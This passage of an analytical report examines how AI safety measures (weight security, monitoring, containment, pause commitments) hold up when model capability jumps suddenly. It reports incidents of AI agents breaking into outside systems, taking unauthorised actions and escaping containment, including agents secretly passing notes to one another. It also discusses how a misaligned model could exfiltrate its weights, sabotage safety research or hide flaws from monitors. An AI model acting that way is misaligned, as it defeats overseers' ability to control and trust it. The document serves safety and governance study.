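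Staged release means giving a model to a small group first and widening access if nothing goes wrong. It limits how many outsiders can misuse a new ability before somebody discovers it. In the 60-day case, however, the model hasn't left the company, and staged release doesn't restrict internal use.

Learning from incidents works well when the first failure is visible and small. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an example from July 2026. While a limited group of staff were using a model built for long tasks, the company saw new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed. It paused access and used what it had learned to build new evaluations.

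A jump makes such lessons less likely to come in time. According to the essay *takes on takeoff*, sudden progress may leave little or no time between a warning and a catastrophe, and methods that worked before the jump may create a false sense of security. In the 60-day case, the first incident might be the theft of the weights, which the company may not discover for months. People can also miss warning signs. OpenAI's agents had been passing notes to one another for months before they broke into Hugging Face, according to the Fortune article *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026).

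Liability makes a company pay for harm after it has happened. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), then all at OpenAI, argued early on that liability would do little if progress came in leaps. They reasoned that a company that leapt years ahead could use its lead to undermine rivals or seize resources, so customers' reactions would matter little to it. Courts could hold it responsible for an accident only if the accident wasn't catastrophic and the law had kept up. They concluded that measures taken beforehand, such as industry self-regulation or international oversight, might then work better than the market and the courts. They added that very fast progress without leaps could have the same effect.

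The threat of a lawsuit can also make a company more careful in advance, but only up to a point. If a disaster would cost $500 billion and the company could pay at most $50 billion, then on purely financial grounds it has reason to count only a tenth of the harm. It also has little reason to guard against an ability it doesn't expect its model to have.

The 2019 argument supports putting measures in place early, but early measures can still fail the other two conditions. An international oversight body that exists on day 0 but acts only on test results is no help on day 30. A body that requires a fixed level of protection at all times could help, if it has set the level high enough.

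Oversight by slightly weaker models does better on timing. People use AI systems they already trust to help judge the work of the next one, so the overseer is running before the jump and doesn't need anyone to notice that the jump has happened. But *takes on takeoff* points out that the method relies on each new model being only a little more capable than its supervisor. In the 60-day case, the overseer is the day-0 version, which can't find unknown security holes. If the new version hides one in some code, the old version will probably approve the code. The overseer may still catch some problems, because checking work is often easier than doing it, but Shah and colleagues accept that supervision gets harder as the gap in ability widens.

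Systems that monitor or contain a running model can also be in place before the jump, but they keep working only as long as the more capable model can't get around them.

### The best case for relying on checks

A jump in capability leaves less time for safety work, but AI systems can also take on more of that work, as Shah and colleagues suggest. A rise that looks like a jump when plotted against time may look ordinary when plotted against the amount of thinking that people and AI systems have put into preparing for it. A company whose research effort has grown sixteenfold in two months could also have sixteen times as much effort to spend on tests and safeguards.

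How much time this saves depends on which parts of the work AI can do. Suppose building a safeguard takes 20 days of design and programming and 10 days of installing equipment and getting decisions from people. If AI does the design and programming sixteen times faster, the total falls from 30 days to a little over 11. The work is then less than three times as fast, while the research that produces new models may be speeding up by much more.

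The defence of gradualist measures also needs AI systems that do safety research honestly. Shah and colleagues describe a process they call bootstrapping, in which an aligned model helps to align its successor, which then does the same for the next one. They accept that their second line of defence, which limits the damage a misaligned model can do, can't support this process. Such a model could sabotage the research in ways that are hard to detect, and preventing severe harm doesn't make a model do its best work. Bootstrapping therefore depends on safe behaviour that training has built into the model, and that behaviour must last as the model's abilities grow, even through a sudden jump.

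Another defence is that a check before release can catch a jump before the public is exposed to it. This defence is strong when the danger is misuse by outsiders, and even Barnett and Thiergart, who are sceptical of evaluations, accept it in principle. If a company never releases an untested version, nobody has to notice the jump on day 30, because the rule keeps that version from the public until after day 60. A required check before release can therefore meet all three conditions for misuse by outsiders.

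However, the test has to be good enough to find the new ability. Barnett and Thiergart say that evaluators must be better than potential attackers at bringing out the model's abilities, which is realistic when the attackers are amateurs but much harder when the attacker is a state. Tests also become less informative over time, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes three causes: models reach the top of the scale, test questions leak into training data, and developers optimise for the score. It recommends permanent independent bodies that renew their tests faster than anyone can game them.

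A release check gives no protection during the 37 days of internal use. Barnett and Thiergart warn that training a powerful misaligned model and using it internally could cause a catastrophe. Gioino reports that Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, told journalists in September 2026 that models inside AI companies hadn't necessarily been through much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Anthropic said in July 2026 that its Claude models had been running without the monitoring and filters used on public versions when they hacked three companies during tests. OpenAI said it had deliberately left safeguards off in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

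Chan called missing safeguards "potentially a factor" in some of the incidents but didn't name a particular case. Testers also have good reason to switch safeguards off, as AISI did for Zero Energy, but doing so can make the check itself dangerous. On day 60 the company may remove the safeguards from a model it still believes is weak and ask it to attack something. If the test environment is only strong enough for the day-0 version, the company could discover the jump only when the test causes an incident.

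The same events give reason for caution about relying on AI for safety work. Chan described the AI tools that investigators used to review the agents' records as "super, super unreliable". Better models may fix that, but a company would need the better tools before the jump or very soon after it.

### Preventing a jump and recovering from one

A company can prevent some jumps instead of having to survive them. A jump is a rise in capability between two checks, so the company can schedule checks by inputs, such as research effort, instead of by date. The invented company whose research effort doubled every 15 days could have tested its model after every doubling, and would then have caught the model at the danger level on day 30. It could also have stopped training until each test was complete. This works as long as capability follows the inputs that the company counts. A new technique that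 needs no extra effort would raise capability without triggering a test.

Recovery begins after the harm. Hospitals can restore their records from backups after an attack, and software companies can fix the holes that a model has exploited. People have to notice the damage, but they don't have to know that a jump caused it. Shah and colleagues include some preparation for recovery in their plans, such as using AI to speed up repairs to the software that runs critical infrastructure.

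Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate prevention from recovery with a simple formula. For disasters that begin with a catastrophe,

chance of permanent loss = chance of a catastrophe × (1 − chance of avoiding permanent loss afterwards)

In an invented example, if the chance of a catastrophe is 10% and the chance of avoiding permanent loss after one is 80%, the overall chance of permanent loss is 2%. Halving the chance of a catastrophe lowers that to 1%, and so does raising the chance of avoiding permanent loss to 90%. The formula doesn't account for what either change would cost or whether it is possible. Recovery can do very little about some harms, since nobody can recall stolen weights once copies have spread.

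Backups don't meet the three conditions for surviving a jump, because they don't stop the more capable model from doing harm. But they may still be a better use of money than a weak barrier that does nothing after day 30.

### Smooth growth can also outrun safeguards

Sienicki and Sienicki also object to focusing on jumps at all, because the control problem can arise without one. If capability keeps growing faster than people's ability to control it, the gap widens even when both grow smoothly. Suppose a safeguard can handle a model 20 points more capable than the present one. If capability grows by 5 points a month and engineers improve the safeguard by 3, the margin disappears after ten months without a jump.

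Smooth growth can produce a sudden change in results, as it does with all-or-nothing tests. *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress* uses chess as an example. Chess engines improved by about 50 points a year on the Elo scale, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. In 2000 a grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer, and ten years later to lose 90%. The Elo formula supports the essay's point, although it implies that such a reversal takes about 760 points, or 15 years at that rate rather than ten.

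As the objection says, a gradualist measure can fail without a jump if the company responds too slowly or ignores what the checks show. But smooth growth gives people a chance to act. In the example with the 20-point margin, a check after four months would show that 12 points remained, and the company could work faster on the safeguard or slow down its training. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a lag in building safeguards does no harm if existing restrictions already cover the change, or if the company delays deployment until the safeguards are ready. In the 60-day case, however, nobody knows that a delay is needed.

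Gradual growth in capability also reduces the margin of measures that can survive a jump. A barrier strong enough for a model 50 points more capable than today's will hold through a jump of 40 points, but its margin will then be only 10 points. Someone has to strengthen it before the next rise, so even these measures need periodic checks.

### Twelve measures against the three conditions

The answers in the table apply to a large jump during internal use, as in the 60-day case. Where an answer depends on something uncertain, the table gives the condition.

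| Measure | In force before the jump? | Works without anyone noticing? | Strong enough for the more capable model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards that a test result triggers | No | No | Perhaps, once engineers have built them |
| Required test before public release | Yes | Yes, since the model stays unreleased by default | Against public misuse, if the test finds the ability; no help during internal use |
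| Staged release | Yes | Partly, by limiting the number of outside users | No, against dangers inside the company |
| Learning from incidents | No | No, someone has to see an incident | Only if the first incident is small |
| After-the-fact liability | The law is; the penalty comes later | Partly, if it makes the company careful in advance | No, if the harm exceeds what the company can pay |
| Oversight by slightly weaker models | Yes | Yes | Doubtful after a large jump |
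| Safety research by AI systems | Only the finished part | Only if it already covers the new ability | If the AI systems do the research honestly and well |
| Monitoring and containment | If the company keeps them on | If they act automatically | If the model can't get round them |
| Security for model weights | If the company has built it in advance | Yes | If it can stop thieves who want the stronger model |
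| Advance commitments | Yes | If they don't wait for a test result | If they demand enough and people keep them |
| Safe behaviour built in during training | Yes | Yes | If it lasts as ability grows |
| Hardware-level controls | If the equipment already contains them | If the limit applies automatically | If neither the model nor its operators can disable them |

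## Keeping model weights from being stolen

A company that discovers a dangerous ability in its model can withdraw the model, but it can't withdraw a stolen copy. Weight security consists of the locks, rules and technical limits meant to prevent such theft. These protections can be in place before a jump in capability, and they work whether or not anyone knows what the model can do. It is much less certain that they will be strong enough.

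### Why theft matters more after a jump

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the most widely used analysis, is by the American research organisation RAND and draws on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. RAND focuses on the weights because they are the product of everything expensive in building a model: computing power, data and research. Training GPT-4 cost a reported $78 million. To use stolen weights, a thief needs only the general layout of the network, which may be possible to infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model. In 2024, running a model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. The thief's copy also runs without the developer's filters or monitoring. By 2024 RAND knew of one leading model, and possibly a second, that had leaked irreversibly.

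In the 60-day case, suppose a thief copies the new version on day 40. Even if the company noticed the theft, it would judge the loss by its last test, which found nothing dangerous, so it wouldn't know to warn software makers that someone had a tool for finding unknown security holes in their products. The thief can start testing the copy at once, while the company won't finish its own tests until day 67. The company may still not know about the theft by then, since most intrusions by the stealthiest groups go on for years before anyone discovers them, according to RAND.

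Outsiders may have no way to study a stolen model if its developer never released it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was making heavy internal use of Model 2, which it didn't plan to release. The company called the model a noticeable improvement for many internal tasks, though a smaller one than Mythos had been earlier in the year. If someone stole a model like that and used it to attack a bank, the bank's defenders would have no public version to test their systems against.

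### RAND's five security levels

RAND identified 38 ways of stealing weights, from guessing passwords and bribing staff to an armed break-in, and asked its experts how feasible each one was for five classes of attacker. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each by the strongest class of attacker it can probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it can probably stop | Some of the protections it adds |
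|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Access controls, multifactor login, standard security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort | Weights only on servers, logs of sensitive actions, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Strict limits on who can reach the weights, interfaces that resist copying, two independent layers of security |
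| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption during use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage with no connection to outside networks, safeguards equal to those for top-secret material, eight independent layers |

Much of the work is reducing the number of people and programs that can access the weights. From SL3 upwards, even authorised staff can access them only through software that lets them run the model but makes copying the weights hard. Some of the experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless only a couple of dozen or so people have access, while others thought such a deep cut unnecessary or unworkable.

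Encryption protects weights while a company stores or moves them, but a processor has to decrypt them to use them. Confidential computing reduces this exposure by decrypting the weights only inside a protected part of the hardware that the rest of the machine can't read. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the next step, although in mid-2024 the technology wasn't ready for everyday use.

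Limiting outgoing data slows theft because a model's weights can fill terabytes. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and the hardware lets out at most 10 gigabytes a day, copying them all would take 200 days, and a thief would have less than a fifth of them after 37 days. A thief could compress the weights, with some loss of quality, so the company would have to allow for compression when setting the limit. The experts disagreed about this measure too. Some thought it extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it would fail to stop thieves and would badly obstruct legitimate use.

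The experts agreed closely on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the highest levels. Some believed that the SL3 protections would stop every attacker, and others that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. A company that adopted everything on RAND's list for SL5 could therefore plausibly claim to be safe from such an operation, but could not prove it.

### How long the top levels take to build

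In 2024 RAND judged that no one could yet achieve Security Level 5 (SL5), that some of the work might take years, and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies. The following year Sella Nevo, who co-wrote the study, estimated in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the United States would still be years away from protecting AI systems against hostile states even if national security suddenly depended on doing so. No existing facility could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against the most capable attackers. Nevo proposed a government-led programme lasting two to three years and put the cost of full-scale secure data centres at tens of billions of dollars.

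The most detailed plan so far is the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from AI companies. It is designed to withstand an operation equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The weights are kept in enclaves, each inside a single building, on a network with no outside connections. Computers in an enclave run only code that the company has tested and signed. A physical limit restricts how much data can leave over the network, and anything larger has to travel on encrypted disks or similar media. These rules would be expensive, and might make it impossible to train one model across several distant data centres.

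The task force wants companies to be able to adopt SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its draft starts with the measures that take longest, such as secure buildings and chips with new protections, because nobody can add these at short notice. Chip makers need years to develop a security feature, so AI companies have to ask for it while the makers are still designing the chip.

Once all this is ready, the task force aims for a company to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. That is much better than several years, but still too slow for the 60-day case. A company that decided on day 67 might not have the protection until about day 250, seven months after the new ability appeared. An option to strengthen security later is therefore a gradualist measure, because someone has to see the need in time to use it. To be protected when the jump comes, the company would have to activate SL5 based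 on a forecast. It could do so before handing most of its research to AI, for example, and a company close to that point is the main user Thiergart and colleagues have in mind.

Under Nevo's plan, the government would first build small prototype facilities that could run models but not train them from scratch. These could shorten the wait by also providing emergency space for models found after training to need the highest protection. A company could move a dangerous model there within days or weeks if the facility had room. But the company would have to discover the danger first, and by then a thief might already have a copy.

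### Where the leading developers stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3, which would be enough to keep out most criminals but not skilled hackers working for a government. Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the White House's National Security Council and has examined how both companies protect themselves, told the newspaper that neither was fully at SL3.

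This evidence is second-hand. Reuters could not verify the report, and Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. But Anthropic's own risk report of August 2026 supports the main point. It describes sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who combine previously unknown flaws, as "out of scope" for the company's current safeguards, and says no frontier developer can yet stop them.

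In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Mehta (2026) reports that Rosen said the companies would need to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control over their suppliers and let fewer employees see sensitive information. These changes could slow the development of new models. Nevo points out that a company bears only part of the harm if a foreign state steals or tampers with its model, and that it may fall behind its rivals if it alone spends heavily on security.

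### What governments could add

Such incentives are one reason to involve governments. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that the US government must treat the security of frontier AI companies as a national security responsibility rather than leave it to them as a business decision. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies could do much more and that the government should require it.

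In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write that governments could share secret intelligence about threats, help companies vet their staff, and pay for protections that no company could justify commercially. The paper draws on consultations with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research. It discloses that four of its twelve contributors work for companies that could profit from its recommendations.

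The experts ranked a national strategy for deterring foreign states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the most important government task. A credible threat of retaliation could be in place before day 30, and it would cover every model a company has, including one whose abilities nobody has measured. But it would depend on the victim eventually noticing the theft and identifying the thief, and a state might decide that a very capable model was worth the punishment.

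### Tying weights to approved hardware

Some developers also have to send their models to customers who insist on running them in their own data centres. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, released a draft standard for this situation, called the Weight Custody Manifest. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, explains how it works:

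1. The developer encrypts the weights and signs a list of conditions that a machine must meet to run them.
2. The customer's machine asks a key server for a challenge that it can use only once.
3. The machine's processors answer with signed evidence of what they are and which program is running.
4. The server checks that the signatures are valid, that the evidence is fresh and that nobody has revoked the certificates behind it.
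5. If everything matches, the server sends the decryption key in a form that only that program on that machine can open. Otherwise it sends nothing.

The developer can also withdraw access if conditions change. A thief who took only the encrypted file could not use it, however capable the model had become.

A serious weakness of the scheme is that the server can't distinguish a genuine machine from an attacker who has extracted the machine's secret signing key. Researchers have documented physical attacks on chips of this kind. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 chip and on AMD and Intel servers, but the public demonstration uses made-up evidence and a placeholder key, so it tests only the logic. The standard applies to copies that leave the developer's servers, so the developer still has to guard the originals.

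### Are the locks strong enough on day 30?

RAND defines each level by the attackers it can stop, so a company can drop a level without changing anything if the attackers improve.

This may already be happening. In a September report on the misuse of its models, Anthropic (2026) found that AI lets attackers work faster, against a broader range of weak points and with fewer resources. According to Riley (2026), Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns. If so, protection designed against criminals will start to face methods that RAND expected only from governments. However, a lone operator with an AI system still lacks much of what a state has. Several of the routes on RAND's list involve placing a spy among the staff, tampering with equipment before delivery, or sending armed men.

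A jump inside one company does not immediately make outside thieves more capable, unless their own models improve at about the same time or someone inside the company uses the new version on their behalf. They also have no new reason to attack until they learn what the new version can do. So in the 60-day case, the more urgent threats on day 30 are the new version itself and a dishonest employee with access to it.

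Staff use that version to work on the company's code and computing clusters, so it starts with access that an outside thief might spend months trying to get. If it is misaligned, it could try to copy its own weights out of the company, and the break-ins at Zero Energy suggest that some current models have the necessary hacking skill. Thiergart and colleagues treat such a model as a kind of insider threat. Many of the measures that stop a state would also stop the model, but their first draft contains none designed specifically for misaligned AI. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked research on AI systems attacking the infrastructure that hosts them among the ten most cost-effective priorities.

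Adding more layers of software security may help less than it seems, because one new skill can weaken many layers at once. If an attacker has a 50% chance of getting through each layer, eight independent layers would let through about one attempt in 250. If a new ability raises that chance to 90%, the same layers would let through 43% of attempts. Encryption can weaken too. Faisal notes that in the week of the Financial Times report, the US government disclosed AI discoveries that threaten some current encryption standards.

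Physical limits are more likely to hold. A model that becomes far better at finding flaws in software still can't send data through a cable that was never installed, or raise a limit built into the hardware. It would have to persuade or deceive a person, or find an unintended way to send a signal, which might carry very little data. RAND reaches a similar conclusion for SL4, where it no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points and calls for specialised hardware to enforce the rules. This gives a company that expects jumps a reason to spend first on isolation and data limits, even though these measures interfere most with daily work.

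### Can defenders find the flaws first?

A model that finds security holes can also help to close them, and its developer has it first. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Anthropic was limiting the release of Mythos, hoping to prevent devastating attacks on banks, power grids and hospitals. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026) describes an open letter from August in which more than 100 signatories warned that there was little time to strengthen defences.

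The value of this head start depends on how many flaws there are to find. Suppose a company's system contains 20 flaws that the new model could discover, and that the defender and the attacker each have a 90% chance of finding any one of them. After the defender has fixed everything it found, the attacker still has an 85% chance of finding at least one remaining flaw. If the system had only two flaws at the start, the chance would be 17%. The defender does better if both sides use the same model, since they will tend to find the same flaws. But the example shows why RAND wants companies to strip down the systems around the weights until people can check everything that is left.

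Nevo also expects defenders to adopt AI tools more slowly than attackers, because defenders have to evaluate a tool, get approval and coordinate changes to critical systems, while attackers can simply start using it. In the 60-day case, nobody knows on day 30 that a better tool exists. A company could get around that by routinely having every new version search the company's own security software for holes. The search would then begin on day 30 whether or not anyone suspected a jump, and a sudden rise in the number of holes found would reveal the jump. However, the company would be relying on a model it hadn't yet tested, and a misaligned model could report minor holes but leave out one it wanted to use.

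### Harm without a theft

Even perfect weight security would only stop the model from leaving. During the 37 days of internal use, a misaligned model could still sabotage the company's research or misuse whatever outside connections its work required. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces the Claude models' break-ins during tests to an outside evaluator's set-up mistake, which had left the models with internet access. In a separate test, AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. Neither case involved stolen weights. Anthropic later acknowledged that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

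A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights, by training another model on its answers (distillation). The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic named Moonshot and DeepSeek among the Chinese companies accused of copying its models. A model in internal use is less exposed to distillation because outsiders can't query it. But if its new ability came from a better training method, that method could leak. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that some methods can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A rival who learned one would still need the computing power and data to use it.

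Some developers deliberately give up control of their models by publishing the weights. Once they have, RAND sees no value in securing particular copies. A developer that keeps its weights private can still withdraw a model, as in a case described in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers worldwide. If it had published the weights, people with copies could have kept using them.

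Publishing a model's weights is riskier when its capabilities can jump suddenly. The developer bases the decision on its latest tests, which may have missed an ability, and users may later find a much better way to draw one out. The developer could then add filters or withdraw the model if it ran only on the developer's own servers, but it can't stop people who have copies of a published model from using the new ability. Open-weight models are also easier to manipulate, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026).

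Open-weight models also limit how long weight security can keep an ability out of general use. Researchers told CBS News that China's embrace of open-weight models is narrowing its gap with the United States. If a freely available model gains the same hacking ability six months after a company's secret one, keeping the secret model's weights safe will have delayed general access by six months. That could be enough time to repair a lot of vulnerable software, if the company finds out on day 67 what its model can do and tells the people who need to make the repairs.

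## Commitments made before the jump

Weight security protects a model from theft, but it doesn't stop the company that owns it from using it too soon. In the 60-day case, staff put the new version to work on day 30 because no rule required them to wait. An advance commitment is a promise or rule, set before a situation arises, about what a developer or government will do in it. It takes little effort to write and can be in force long before a jump. Whether it helps on day 30 depends on what triggers it and on whether the company still keeps it when doing so becomes expensive.

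### Two ways to word a promise to stop

Many company promises take the form "continue unless danger is shown". METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists a commitment to halt development if dangerous capabilities emerge before the safeguards are ready. OpenAI's April 2025 framework has such a rule for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches the "Critical" level in any of these areas, the company must halt development until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough.

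A model can reach "Critical" for self-improvement either by becoming a superhuman research scientist or by speeding up progress to five times its 2024 pace for several months. At that pace, a new generation of models would arrive about every four weeks, so a company that waited for the second sign could have built three generations before its own rule required it to stop.

A "stop unless safety is shown" commitment reverses the default of carrying on. Work on a model, or its use, stops at a set point and resumes only when someone has made the case that it is safe. OpenAI's proposal to require safety documentation for frontier reinforcement learning takes this form. Anthropic moved partway towards it in October 2024, when it began to require a positive argument that its models were far enough from the danger thresholds. But it required a full assessment only after a fourfold rise in effective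 computing power or six months of post-training improvements, and the default between assessments was still to carry on.

In the 60-day case, the two wordings lead to very different results, even if the company keeps its word both times.

| | "Continue unless danger is shown" | "Stop unless safety is shown" |
|---|---|---|
| Day 30 | Staff start using the new version | Staff keep using the day-0 version while testers examine the new one |
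| Day 37 | The new version is in use and untested | The company learns of the dangerous ability |
| Day 60 | The scheduled check begins | The new version is still out of use, unless the company has built safeguards for it |
| Day 67 | The company learns of the ability and stops | No change |
| Days in use under the old safeguards | 37 | 0 |

A default stop therefore works even if nobody notices the jump, but only if it covers every change to the weights and applies to training as well as use. Post-training changes the weights constantly, and a company could treat the day-30 version as a minor update that the day-0 approval already covers. If the rule applies only to "significant" changes, somebody still has to notice that a change is significant, and the rule was meant to work without that. A rule that covers any change avoids this problem, but staff would always be working with a version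 at least a week old. A rule about use also doesn't cover training, where models run code and can attack other systems. To cover training, the company would have to interrupt it at fixed intervals.

The rule also has to be strict about evidence, because a default stop turns back into measure-and-respond if an old test result is enough to show safety. Under the industry recommendations in Anthropic's policy, the argument that a model won't commit serious sabotage can at first rely heavily on the model's limited ability. Later it has to draw on internal restrictions, monitoring and evidence that the model has no tendency to deceive. Only this later evidence might still hold after a jump. The policy also warns that AI systems may by then be doing much of the analysis behind the argument, and could manipulate it.

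The default matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it often is. Anthropic reported that by February 2026 its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing them didn't prove that the risk was high, and laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended. Anthropic added the safeguards as a precaution, but a company that had promised to stop only when danger was shown could have carried on throughout.

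A company can also tie its safeguards to something easier to observe than a dangerous ability. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer should have ready by the time AI agents do most of its research and engineering. It sets that point at when losing the agents would reduce the company's productivity more than dismissing half its engineers and researchers. Managers would probably notice this point approaching, and it would come before many of the jumps that automated research might cause. But most of the safeguards take over two years to prepare, and the paper describes its thresholds as non-binding aids to communication.

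### Why companies break promises they meant to keep

A promise to pause is easiest to make when it is least likely to matter. Suppose companies A and B compete for a market worth $100 billion. Both promised to pause if their models became dangerous, and both models are now dangerous. If both companies pause or both continue, they split the market equally. If only one continues, it takes $80 billion and the other gets $20 billion. Each company that continues also adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would cost each company $100 billion, which lowers each company's expected payoff by $10 billion.

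| Expected result, in billions of dollars | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A 50, B 50 | A 10, B 70 |
| A continues | A 70, B 10 | A 30, B 30 |

A is $20 billion better off if it continues, whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both continue and end up with $30 billion each, although they would have had $50 billion each if both had kept their promises.

When A made its promise, B may have been years behind. In that case, A would have taken $80 billion whether or not it paused, and continuing would only have added the risk of a disaster. The promise was sincere and in A's interest, but keeping it became costly when B caught up.

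A jump can make breaking the promise even more tempting, just when the promise is most needed. If the new models are so capable that a company continuing alone would take $95 billion, it would gain $35 billion by breaking the promise, up from $20 billion.

### What makes a promise hold

A law can change these numbers. In the example, a fine of more than $20 billion, if it were certain to be imposed, would make pausing the better choice for each company, whatever the other did. After the jump, the fine would have to exceed $35 billion. Existing penalties are much smaller. New York's RAISE Act, which will make large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents from January 2027, sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). A government could also block the work directly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier,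 Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes that US law require outside testing, a limit on AI that improves itself, and a risk assessment each time a company starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally. He wants the government to be able to stop either activity if the risk is unacceptable.

A fine deters a breach only if someone is likely to discover it. If outside auditors would catch half of all breaches, the fine in the example has to exceed $40 billion instead of $20 billion. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called placing independent evaluators inside AI companies the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. Anthropic committed to admitting them without waiting for its rivals. But according to GovAI, the company's written policy from February still relies largely on self-reporting and requires outside review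 of its risk reports only under narrow conditions.

Automatic triggers take the decision away from people who might be tempted to put it off. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a nearly automatic rule that OpenAI introduced in August 2026, which applies the principle "stop unless safety is shown" on a small scale. If the company's monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity.

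A real test came on 20 September, when a research model found a gap in the filters meant to keep it offline and contacted an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), an alert went out within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. That was about two hours longer than the August rule gives staff to dismiss an alert.

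OpenAI has since rebuilt the mechanism. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes a system that automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The new system responds faster, but the monitor still has to detect the escape, and a model with new hacking skills may be better at hiding one. Controls in chips and data-centre equipment could enforce a halt without relying on the same software.

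Companies can also make their promises depend on one another. Suppose A and B each promise to pause for as long as the other does. If B secretly continues, it benefits only until A finds out and resumes. If gains build up evenly over time, B gains less by cheating than by keeping its promise, as long as A notices before the contest is half over. So a reciprocal promise depends more on good inspection than on large fines.

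Anthropic included promises of this kind in its February policy. If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with a similarly capable model has strong safety measures, it will delay until its own measures at least match theirs. Neither promise applies when a rival with weak safety measures is close behind, which is when the temptation to continue is strongest. Both require Anthropic to know what its own model can do and to have clear evidence about its competitors' models. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack this information.

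### The antitrust obstacle

Competition law makes reciprocal promises harder. It generally bars competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, because customers then pay more or get less. A joint pause in developing better products can look like such an agreement. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination were legally challenging and would need government support.

The same month, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver covering safety talks, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's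 *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had already raised the idea of a joint voluntary pause with his staff, and notes that rivals might be hard to persuade. A law that required every company to pause under the same conditions would avoid much of the legal problem, because each company would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with its competitors.

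### The promise Anthropic withdrew

The first version of Anthropic's policy, published in September 2023, contained the best-known promise to pause. As quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if their growth outstripped the company's ability to follow its safety procedures. Anthropic also described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophe without adequate safeguards. This commitment was not a default stop because it applied only once Anthropic had established that a model was that capable, which in the 60-day case would have been on day 67.

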